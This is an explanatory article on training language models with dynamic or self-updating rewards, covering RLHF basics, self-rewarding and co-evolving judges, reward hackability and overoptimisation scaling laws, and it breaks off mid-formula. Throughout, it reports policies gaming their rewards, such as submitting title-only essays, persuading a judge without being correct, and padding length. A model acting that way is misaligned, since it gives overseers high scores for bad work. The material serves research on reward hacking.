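# Risks of training language models to form their own goals and preferences through a dynamic reward system

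## What is a dynamic reward, and what would it mean for a model to have its own goals?

In machine learning, a reward is a number that a training procedure uses to measure how good an output was. Developers use rewards to turn a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, writes code and declines some requests. The rule that produces the reward usually stays the same throughout this training. With a dynamic reward, the rule changes during training or use in response to data that the model produced or influenced. These changes can correct mistakes in the rule, but they also let the model's outputs affect what later training rewards, so the model could end up with goals that nobody chose.

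### How reward training works

Training starts without any reward. A language model assigns probabilities to text, which is split into chunks called tokens. It predicts the next token from the ones before it and repeats this step to produce a whole passage, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on training language models. In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. The result is a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Pretraining does not mark either continuation as more helpful.

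Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds that judgement. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the base model on examples of good answers, and then take three steps.

First, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a human rater picks the better one. This suits tasks that have no answer key. For example, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and got two respectable poems. A reader can choose between them even though no formula determines which is better.

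Second, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually a language model with a small extra part that outputs a single score. The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(a rater prefers A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Under the formula, the chance that a rater prefers A is about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result because, as Lambert notes, only the difference between scores matters. Developers then adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The error on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The error is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked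 B, so a choice the model rated less probable changes the scores more. A reward model fitted this way learns to rank the kinds of answers that raters saw and has to extrapolate to rank other kinds.

Third, developers train the policy, which is the model seen as a rule that turns inputs into outputs. Without further input from the raters, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

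Left to run freely, the third step can push a policy into strange territory. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and readable mathematical reasoning with wildly wrong answers. Most RLHF systems therefore include a KL penalty (for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). Developers keep a copy of an earlier model as a reference and subtract a cost from the reward:

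reward used in training = score − β · log(p / q)

Here p is the probability the policy assigns to an answer, q is the probability the reference model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is 100 times as likely as the reference model to write an answer, the logarithm is about 4.6, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.46 points. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence. The penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model has training examples, but it cannot correct the reward model's errors inside that region.

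### Frozen rewards and moving ones

In standard RLHF, developers freeze the reward model before they train the policy, so it stays fixed as the policy changes. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the current reward shapes each policy update, and the updated policy then changes the answers that the reward has to grade. A reward that worked well at the start can therefore fail later. The policy may learn to produce answers that score highly without being good (reward hacking), or new kinds of answers that the criteria do not cover. Its answers may also receive such similar scores that the training algorithm has few differences to learn from.

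A dynamic reward system trains version 1 of the policy against reward R₁, builds R₂ partly from that policy's answers, trains version 2 against R₂, and so on. A frozen system instead trains every version against the same reward, R. The four main ways to update a dynamic reward differ most in who can influence the update.

The oldest method is to refresh the reward model with new human labels. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that their reward models grew less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of examples there. They therefore trained the best policy they could and asked crowdworkers to compare its answers. They added these comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and policy on the mixture, and repeated the process. To check that the benefit did not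 come simply from having more data, they compared two policies based on datasets of equal size, one with about 44,000 of the original comparisons and the other with an even mixture of original and newer ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy based on the mixture. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), this team and the developers of Llama 2 typically repeated the cycle every week.

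When a reward model is retrained on fresh labels, the raters and the developers who instruct them have the most direct influence on it. The policy also has some influence, because it produces the answers that raters compare. Reward training tends to narrow the range of those answers, which leaves the next reward model with less varied evidence. Bai and colleagues partly offset this by showing raters answers from several versions of the policy at once.

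Developers can remove the raters from the cycle and let the policy score its own answers, which is known as self-rewarding training. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model write four candidate answers to each prompt and score each out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became training data for the next version of the model. People influence such an update only through what they supply in advance, which in this case was about 3,200 example answers, 1,630 example evaluations and the wording of the scoring rubric.

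Another design keeps the judge separate but trains it alongside the policy. In *ARCO* (2026), a method for agents that complete tasks in several steps, the two models learn from the same attempts. As the policy improves, it makes new kinds of mistakes, and the judge adjusts to them. The judge's adjusted scores are then used to update the policy. The part that changes is often a rubric, a written list of criteria for the judge to apply.

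Who influences a "co-evolving" judge depends on what it learns from, and the label covers judges with steady outside correction as well as judges with almost none. The judge in *ARCO* learns to score each step so that the scores add up to the reward for the whole attempt, which ties it to outcomes. The system in *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) can run on separate copies of a single model, with a fixed collection of ranked answers as its anchor and no external judge. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) lists earlier systems that used preference labels, expert annotations or external validators, and presents a method that relies on neither outside labels nor task-specific checkers.

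*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) is a borderline case of a dynamic reward. Its judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, and a new criterion with half of the total weight takes effect after every fixed number of training steps. The reward changes on a set schedule, so the policy's answers do not affect how it changes.

Finally, developers can keep updating the reward after release, using people's ratings or the success and failure of real tasks. This gives influence over the reward to every user, to anyone who poses as a user, and to the company that decides which signals count as success. The policy also gains influence, because its answers affect the people who react to them. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, warned that tuning popular models on user experience can create complex feedback, in which desired capabilities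 come and go as training repeats.

### What counts as a goal or a preference

Whether a dynamic reward could give a model "its own goals" depends on what the phrase means. A workable definition is based only on behaviour. A system has a goal if it consistently brings about some outcome across different situations, even when that requires a different route. In this sense, a chess program that wins against all kinds of opponents has the goal of winning. A system has a preference if it consistently chooses one sort of option over another when the wording, order and setting change. A chatbot that picks whichever option comes first in a list does not prefer that option, because its choice changes when the list is reordered.

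A system can meet both definitions without being conscious, and stable choices are not enough to show whether it has experiences.

Economists have a mathematical version of the same idea. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if someone's preferences meet a few consistency conditions, a single numerical scale, called a utility function, can represent them. One condition is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. *Lecture 8*, from Lambert's course, identifies this theorem as the justification for fitting a single score in RLHF, but notes that human preferences meet essentially none of the conditions. They drift during labelling, depend on how a question is framed, and can be circular. Lambert also reports that some behavioural economists think a "preference" may be no more than a convenient summary of habits, norms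 and duties. Since people are consistent only to a degree, there is no reason to require perfect consistency from a model. A claim that a model prefers something should include a measurement of how reliably the model chooses it, and over what range of situations.

For a goal to be the model's *own*, the pattern must also come from training rather than from the current instructions, so that it persists when the instructions change. Developers want models to have many goals of this kind, such as giving accurate answers, but the risk comes from unintended ones.

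### Two routes to an unintended goal

In ordinary RLHF, the training algorithm uses the reward to change the policy's parameters, so that behaviour that earned high scores becomes more common. The policy does not read its score, and the reward does not directly give it a goal. The scoring can be wrong, and even when it is right, the policy can learn the wrong thing from it.

Reward misspecification is a gap between the intended reward, which is what the developers want to score highly, and the implemented reward, which is what the training system actually scores highly. Bai and colleagues saw an example in early policies that were over-trained for harmlessness and urged users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy.

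The implemented reward can differ widely from the intended one. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on school mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning suppressed. The intended reward was for correct answers, but the implemented reward was a model's own verdicts, so training rewarded whatever persuaded that judge. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers, measured against a hidden answer key, stayed at 20%.

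Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when every score is right. Suppose developers reward a model for correct answers, but in every training exercise the user suggests the correct answer. The model could learn to agree with the user, and it would then keep agreeing when the user was wrong. To prevent this, developers would need to include exercises in which the user is mistaken. Changing the scoring rule would not help, because it already scores every answer correctly.

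A moving reward could worsen both misspecification and misgeneralisation. If the reward is misspecified, its errors can feed back into the rule that sets it. Suppose a policy scores its own answers and gives high marks to confident wrong ones. Training makes those answers more common and also produces the next judge, which may rate them even higher. Rising scores are then hard to interpret, because they could come from a better policy or a more lenient judge. Misgeneralisation could worsen because training never rewards one goal for long. A policy trained under ten versions of a judge has learned from all ten, and one habit that scores well under every version is working out what the current judge rewards and supplying it. Researchers call this reward-seeking. A policy may also keep a habit after the reward that encouraged it has changed.

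A frozen reward, however, keeps its mistakes, and a policy trained to score well on it continues to exploit them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared one round of RLHF with four, using small models and a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters. After one round, policies that had moved far from their starting point got negative scores from the gold model. When the researchers refreshed the reward model and restarted from the original policy each round, scores stayed positive at the same distance. The gains faded after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. When they instead carried each policy forward into the next round, it failed to recover from earlier over-training, even though the reward model had improved.

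*EvoLM* (2026) similarly found that policies did better with rubrics that changed alongside them than with rubrics that the researchers trained first and then froze, although the frozen rubrics were more accurate on a fixed test. A judge apparently needs to be good at grading the policy's current answers, which change during training. New data could also help reduce misgeneralisation. After release, the over-agreeable model would soon encounter users who make wrong suggestions, and a reward updated on those conversations could penalise it for agreeing.

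The source of the corrections matters a great deal. The gold model in Wolf and colleagues' experiment never changed, and the policy could not influence it. Such a source is called an external anchor. Proof checkers and fixed answer keys can serve as external anchors, and so can fresh human labels if the policy cannot influence the people who give them. In Zhou's experiment, the answer key was used to measure the damage but not to set the reward, and adding more judges was a poor substitute for an anchor. A strict panel of models from three different families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that training had produced.

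## How do training systems that update their own judge work?

Developers let a judge change during training mainly because human labels are expensive and because a frozen judge eventually stops helping the model improve. Yuan and colleagues point out that the Llama 2 team used more than a million human annotations. However much developers spend on labels, people will struggle to tell a model's good answers from its better ones once it outperforms them at a task.

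A frozen judge also stops being useful once it gives every answer full marks. Many training algorithms take several of the policy's answers to one prompt and reward each according to how far its score is above the group's average, so if all the scores are equal, the policy learns nothing. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), every policy ended up with almost the highest possible reward from the judge used to train it, but scores from a much larger judge still differed between policies. Those scores rose for policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring, and showed severe reward hacking in policies trained against judges that did not.

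### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Most later work builds on a design from January 2024. Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on example answers written by people and example evaluations written by a model. They kept only the evaluations that ranked answers in the same order as human raters had.

In each round, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts in the style of the human ones. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each answer three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. The rubric gave one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The best and worst answers formed a pair unless their scores were equal. The model then trained on these pairs before it judged the next round.

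The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the model to make the winning answer in each pair more probable relative to the losing one. The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. None of these pairs taught the model how to judge, but its standards still changed because it uses the same parameters to write answers and to score them.

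Yuan and colleagues tested three versions of their model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The first version, trained only on the starting examples, won 9.94% of the comparisons. The second won 15.38% and the third 20.44%. The model's judging also improved, but much less. The first version agreed with people about which of two answers was better 78.7% of the time, and the third 81.7%. The researchers suspect that judging improved because the model became better at following instructions in general, including instructions to grade an answer.

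These gains should be discounted somewhat, because the average answer more than doubled in length over the three versions and evaluators tend to rate longer answers more highly. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Of the answers that the third version scored five out of five, human raters had ranked only 43% first. The researchers' choice of wording for the rubric also affected the judge far more than the two rounds of self-training did. Before any training as a judge, the model agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time under the chosen rubric and 26.6% under an alternative.

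The loop also relied more on outside models than its name suggests. The prompts came from a different model, and the researchers used Claude 2 to decide when to stop each round. They ran the loop only to the third version of the model and left reward hacking and safety for later study.

### Why the training signal fades

Running the loop for longer exposes a weakness in how it forms pairs. The winner and the loser come from the same model, so as the model improves, its worst answer gets closer in quality to its best. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and had an outside model score the pairs. The gap between the winners' and losers' scores shrank ninefold.

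The mathematics of DPO shows why this matters. For one pair of answers, the change to the model's parameters is proportional to

β · (1 − σ(m)) · (g_chosen − g_rejected)

Here g_chosen is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the chosen answer more probable, and g_rejected is the same for the rejected answer. The number m measures how much more strongly the policy favours the chosen answer than the previous version did. σ maps m to a fraction between 0 and 1, so the middle term can shrink an update but never enlarge it. If the two answers are near-paraphrases, the two directions are almost the same, so their difference is close to zero and the update is too. The policy then learns very little, even though the judge still picks one answer as better each time.

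The fade was gradual in practice. Ordinary self-rewarding still raised the AlpacaEval score in the fourth round, but the score on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, peaked in the third.

Wang and colleagues restored the contrast by changing the source of both losing and winning answers. They also drew losing answers from the original model, which stay poor as the current model improves. For winning answers, they trained a temporary "future" version of the model and used its best answer whenever the current model scored it higher. With similar amounts of computation, the win rate rose from 19.69% to 29.44%. Most of the gain came from the original model's answers, since that change alone brought the win rate to 29.06% over four rounds.

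This repair strengthens the signal but doesn't make it more accurate, because the model's own scores still pick the winners. A fading signal also limits how far a biased judge can push a policy, so restoring the signal lets the judge push it further. Both the ordinary and the repaired method did better with a dedicated outside judge of 13 billion parameters than with self-judging. A six-billion-parameter outside judge did about as well as self-judging. Self-judging seems attractive because it is cheap and available, not because a model has special insight into its own answers.

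### Two ways to update a separate judge

Some developers keep the judge separate from the policy and train it on its own labels. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, trained a reward model on 15% of a human-labeled dataset and then had it label the rest. The reward model estimated the probability that each answer in a pair was good. The researchers first kept pairs in which one answer scored above 0.55 and the other below 0.45, and retrained the reward model on them. When such pairs ran short, they switched to pairs whose probabilities differed widely, and they stopped when those ran out too.

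Accuracy rose by 7.88 percentage points on average. In one case it rose from 56.9% to 68.6%, close to the 70.5% reached with the full set of human labels. Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that accuracy improves or holds steady, but it assumes that the reward model starts out better than chance and that its confident labels are right more often than wrong in every round. A sceptic would dispute much of the second assumption, because a reward model with a consistent bias is confidently wrong, and a threshold of 0.55 lets labels count as confident even when the model is not very sure of them.

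Huang and colleagues trained the policy only after the reward model had settled, so the policy could not influence the labels. As future work, they suggest feeding the policy's answers back into the reward model, which would make the reward fully dynamic.

Meta Policy Optimization changes the judge's instructions but not its parameters. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) trained a small policy to write essays, which a much larger model scored against a rubric. After every ten batches of training, a third model read a sample of essays, their scores and the current rubric. It looked for loopholes and unfair scores, proposed rubric changes for each essay and merged them into a new rubric. One training run included 40 revisions.

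When a judge with 72 billion parameters applied a fixed rubric written by experts, the policy learned to submit a title with no essay, and the judge often gave these titles four or five out of five. Two repeat runs also failed. In comparisons by GPT-4o, the resulting policy was rated 706 on a chess-style scale, below the untrained model's 889. The policy trained with the changing rubric reached 1244.

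Title-only essays also appeared under the changing rubric, as did answers in Chinese and very short answers, but the third model detected them and rewrote the criteria. The final rubrics also beat one that researchers had refined by hand over more than 60 training runs. Results on other tasks were less clear. The gain in mathematics was under two points, and on summaries GPT-4o judged a policy trained with a fixed rubric to be better, though GPT-4o had helped write that rubric.

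The third model's parameters never changed, and it was at least 20 times the size of the policy it oversaw. Kim and colleagues therefore showed that a large, fixed overseer can detect when a small policy exploits its reward. It is harder to say whether an overseer can do this for a policy its own size, which is the question that matters for frontier models. Raw rewards are a poor guide to the answer because revisions tended to add criteria and widen the scale, so scores rose partly because more points were available.

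### J-Zero

Training a judge on its own verdicts appears circular, because its errors feed back into its training. The judge can become more consistent this way without becoming more accurate.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest reply to this charge so far. The system trains its judge on pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced, not by the judge's own scores. A Challenger writes tasks, a Solver answers them and a Judge scores the answers between 0 and 1. The Challenger and Solver start as copies of one base model, while the Judge is a separate reward model.

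In each iteration, the Challenger trains first. It gets a higher reward for tasks that the Solver handles badly. If the Solver's answers to a task average 0.7, the Challenger gets 0.3, minus a penalty if the task closely resembles others in the batch. Without that penalty, it could write the same hard task over and over. The researchers then collect a larger pool of tasks and keep those on which the Solver's scores vary most, because the Solver can't learn from a task that always gets the same score. The Solver trains on these tasks to raise its scores. Finally, the Judge trains on two kinds of pairs.

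*Role-asymmetry pairs* consist of the Solver's and the Challenger's answers to the same task. The Solver's answer always counts as better, because the Challenger has been trained only to pose tasks, not to answer them as the Solver has.

*Subtask-amplification pairs* contain two answers to the same task. The Solver writes the first in a single attempt. For the second, the Challenger splits the task into three to five smaller ones, the Solver answers each, and the Challenger combines the results. The combined answer always counts as better. For a family's week-long trip to Paris, for example, the subtasks covered transport, hotels, activities and restaurants, and a final one put the itinerary together. These pairs are meant to show the Judge answers slightly better than the Solver can yet write in one attempt, so that the Judge can recognise answers of that quality when the Solver begins to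 produce them.

The Judge learns from both kinds of pairs with the Bradley-Terry method used in ordinary RLHF. If it overrates confident answers, its scores cannot make those answers win, and training on pairs in which the plainer answer wins will counteract the bias.

Chu and colleagues compared J-Zero with two other systems that also generate their own tasks. R-Zero rewards answers that agree with the majority of the model's attempts, and G-Zero has no judge. Averaged over two model sizes, J-Zero beat the stronger of the two by 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and by 8.0 points on open-ended tasks, such as creative writing. With the smaller model, J-Zero kept improving through all ten iterations, while the other two systems peaked at the second and then declined.

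A version with a frozen Judge improved about as fast as the version with an updated Judge for three iterations, then levelled off. It finished 1.66 points lower on checkable tasks and 4.44 points lower on open-ended ones, which is good evidence that updating the Judge sustained the improvement.

### What the construction guarantees

The construction guarantees that the Judge's scores do not decide which answer wins, but the winning answer may not be better. Chu and colleagues checked this by showing the pairs to an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first iteration, it chose the Solver's answer over the Challenger's 87.9% of the time, but chose the combined answer over the single attempt only 21.1% of the time. Splitting up a task does not help a Solver that cannot yet do the parts. Because the Judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds of pair, only about 55% of its first labels matched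 Claude's choices, slightly better than chance.

The combined answers did not win a majority until the fourth iteration, and later they won 70 to 80% of the time. Over the same period, the corresponding figure for role-asymmetry pairs fell to about 66%, as the tasks became too hard for either model to answer well. Measurements showed that the two kinds of pair compensated for each other, which the rules for building them could not have ensured.

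The Judge could also influence its labels indirectly. Suppose it slightly overrates answers that open with reassurance. The Solver learns to open with reassurance, but the Challenger, which isn't trained to answer, does not. The reassuring answer now counts as better in every role-asymmetry pair, so the next Judge overrates reassurance a little more. The rule assumes that training improved the Solver's answers, but the Judge directed that training. Subtask-amplification pairs should weaken this effect because both sides contain the Solver's writing.

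Results on RM-Bench, an independent benchmark for reward models, are evidence against the worst version of this worry. The Judge's average accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over the run, and its accuracy on the hardest comparisons, where the better answer has the plainer style, rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. A Judge that was increasingly favouring polish should have got worse at these comparisons. J-Zero's Solver also got more mathematics problems right, measured against answer keys that played no part in its training, whereas Zhou found that a judge's approval could rise sharply while accuracy stayed flat.

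Part of this result depended on what the researchers supplied. "Zero data" means that they provided no tasks or labels during training, but they did provide the Judge, an existing reward model that other researchers had built from preference data curated by people and AI. For the smaller model, training with the Judge frozen achieved about four fifths of the total gain on checkable tasks and three fifths on open-ended ones. Neither rival method had such a Judge, so part of J-Zero's lead over them reflects preferences that came from outside the loop. The Challenger's instructions also included human choices, such as a list of task types and a limit on how many tasks could be mathematical.

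J-Zero is therefore good evidence against the claim that a judge cannot improve on labels generated inside the loop. It does not show that a judge could start from nothing, or that one that started with the wrong values would acquire the right ones. The evidence also comes from small models, with policies of at most eight billion parameters. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model, J-Zero's lead over the best rival shrank to 1.1 points on checkable tasks and 0.3 on open-ended ones.

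### What benchmark gains reveal about goals

Benchmark scores measure how well a model performs, and models with quite different goals can perform equally well. As long as the Judge rewards correct answers, a Solver that aims to answer correctly and one that aims to please the Judge would write the same solution to a mathematics problem and get the same mark. J-Zero's 4.2-point gain shows that the Solver became more capable, which is consistent with either goal.

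The 8.0-point gain is even more ambiguous, because language models also graded the open-ended benchmarks. A Solver that had learned what such graders tend to score highly would improve on these benchmarks whether or not people found its answers more useful. Chu and colleagues used different models for grading and for training, and they corrected for length on one benchmark. These precautions rule out the crudest explanations, but not biases that the models share.

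To tell the two Solvers apart, researchers would have to test them in varied situations where the correct answer differs from the pleasing one, and see whether each Solver's choice stays the same. The title-only essays that Kim and colleagues reported come closest to such a test, because the policy produced essays that scored high but were not good. But those essays show only a habit on the kind of prompt where training had rewarded it. Nobody checked whether the policy would look for a similar shortcut in a different task, under a different judge.

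## Why can optimising a learned reward depart from what developers intended?

The title-only essays are a case of Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The judge's score was a fair guide to an essay's quality until the model was trained to raise it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a human example, in which universities rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings.

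The rule of thumb is too vague to design a training system around. It doesn't specify how far developers can optimise a measure before it fails, or whether replacing the measure from time to time would help.

### When a reward is hackable

Skalse and colleagues call the implemented reward a proxy and the intended reward the true reward. The proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If J(π) is the average reward that policy π earns, this means that there are two policies, π and π′, for which

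J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. That proxy is therefore hackable. A proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is not hackable, because any change that raises its score gains the owner at least one point from the attic and bedroom and loses at most one from the kitchen.

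That safety disappears if the robot can choose its actions at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and randomly cleans the attic half the time. The owner gets 1.5 points on average, and the proxy averages 0.5. If the robot switches to cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises to 1 but the owner's total falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system may use any mixture of actions, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives all policies the same score. The proof relies on average reward being the sum of each action's reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action. Two rewards that rank policies differently increase in different directions, so some small shift in these frequencies raises one and lowers the other. Language models pick their words at random from a probability distribution,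 so this result applies to them. For a finite list of policies, imperfect but unhackable proxies do exist under certain conditions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrected those conditions.

Under this strict definition, a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders. This holds even if training would never move from one policy to the other, so the theorem does not show that most training runs go wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a more practical test, which counts a policy as reward hacking if, after training on the proxy, it earns less true reward than the policy it started from.

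Under the strict definition, when a reward changes in steps, checking each version only against the one before can miss a conflict with the original. In the robot example without randomness, the reward might first cover all three rooms, then drop the kitchen, then drop the bedroom. Neither change creates a conflict with the previous version, but the final reward, for the attic alone, conflicts with the original.

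### True reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how soon a learned reward fails. They used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers, because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score, which developers in a real project could not see.

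They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method, best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: true reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − b·log d)

Here a sets how fast true reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly the reward model's errors later reduce it. Both a and b differ between methods and depend on the reward model and its training data. Larger reward models had a smaller b.

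This example uses best-of-n with illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25. The reward model's own score grew roughly in proportion to the distance d, so the example assumes it gains one point per unit of d.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |

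True reward peaks at a distance of a/2b, which is 2. Picking the best of 22,000 answers gives no more true reward than picking the best of six, although the reward model's score is three times as high. A developer who watched only that score would see it rise steadily, even after true reward had started to fall.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results up to 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, the fitted curve for true reward peaks where log d equals a/b − 1, with d the distance from the initial policy and a and b fitted constants. True reward falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. For a policy five times larger, true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

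Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the reward model learns to reward length and continues to do so well past the point where it helps. Random errors in the reward model would not explain the fall. If true reward and the errors were independent, normally distributed and equally variable, true reward would rise on average half as fast as the score, but it would keep rising.

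A KL penalty did not solve this problem. In these experiments it had the same effect as stopping training early, and true reward at any given distance from the original model was no higher with the penalty than without it. The researchers warn that this result could depend on their settings.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgements as a substitute for true reward. Correcting for answer length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

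Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data, for which the 2022 experiments had produced no clean rule. According to their theory, the largest achievable gain grows as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that training allows. They treat optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, so the gain grows very slowly with N. A divergence of K lets a policy choose as if from e^K draws, while M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers. The smaller of these numbers sets the limit.

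Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted the results far better than growth in proportion to M or to its square root, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model.

Under this rule, the distance developers should let a policy move grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data they have. More data would also bring little extra gain. Where the number of comparisons, M, is the limit, doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. However, the theory assumes that developers choose which answers to compare before they know anything about which are good. Refitting a reward model on an improved policy's answers breaks that assumption, so it could do better than the theory predicts.

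### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

A reward model can do very well in tests on the starting policy's answers, yet training against it can still produce a terrible policy. Suppose it correctly scores 999 in every 1,000 of those answers at around zero, but gives 10 to the remaining one, which is a rare type of worthless answer. It would pick the better of two answers from the starting policy at least 99.8% of the time, but training could still teach the policy to give mostly the worthless type.

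If the policy is then trained with a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. With β at 1, the multiplier for the worthless answers is about 22,000, and their share of the output rises from 0.1% to 96%. With β at 2, their share rises only to 13%, but the stronger penalty holds back real improvements in the same way.

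A reward model's average error can be small on the answers it was trained on and much larger on those the policy produces later. Researchers call this change in the answers distribution shift. It differs from ordinary distribution shift, such as when a medical model is used on patients from a new hospital, because training the policy to score highly moves it towards answers that the reward model overrates.

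*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model trained on the starting policy's answers is a statistically inconsistent estimate for the updated policy, so its error may not shrink to zero however many of those answers developers collect. The paper proposes retraining the reward model with more weight on old comparisons that resemble the current policy's answers. This improved results on summarisation and chat without new labels, but it cannot supply information about answers that the starting policy never wrote.

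*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) judges a reward model by the true reward achieved by a policy trained with it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers instead mostly evaluate reward models by how accurately they separate good answers from bad, and that this accuracy may not match their usefulness in training. Many reward models also do worse when problems come from a new field, get harder, or include reasoning in an unfamiliar format.

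A reward model's accuracy can be a misleading measure of how well it trains a policy, even without reward hacking. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy improves slowly if the reward model gives similar scores to all the policy's answers, even if it ranks them correctly. A less accurate reward model can improve the policy faster if its scores are more spread out. The spread depends on the policy's answers, so a reward model that works well for one policy may work poorly for another, including a later version of the same policy.

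### Stale rewards and exploited rewards

A reward is stale when it no longer separates good from bad among the policy's current answers. It is exploited when the policy has shifted towards answers that the reward scores too highly.

Developers can use fresh human labels to tell a stale reward from an exploited one. If the reward is stale, its scores cluster together or agree with the labels little better than chance, and output quality stops improving. If the policy is exploiting the reward, scores keep rising while people rate the outputs lower. New labels may be enough to fix a stale reward. After exploitation, the policy has also learned unwanted behaviour that a better reward model does not automatically remove.

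A model can learn to exploit a reward that is not updated as the model changes. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a reward to distinguish human demonstrations from a three-billion-parameter model's answers, using eight features that included length. Length initially helped to tell them apart. When the researchers froze the reward, the model kept lengthening its answers, from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, and moved away from the human examples it was supposed to imitate. Refitting the reward on the model's recent answers suppressed this. The researchers recommend refitting for that reason, although it did not always make the answers better overall.

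### What refitting can repair

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to predict what refitting would achieve. Suppose developers split a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. Adding up the rounds gives

true reward = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

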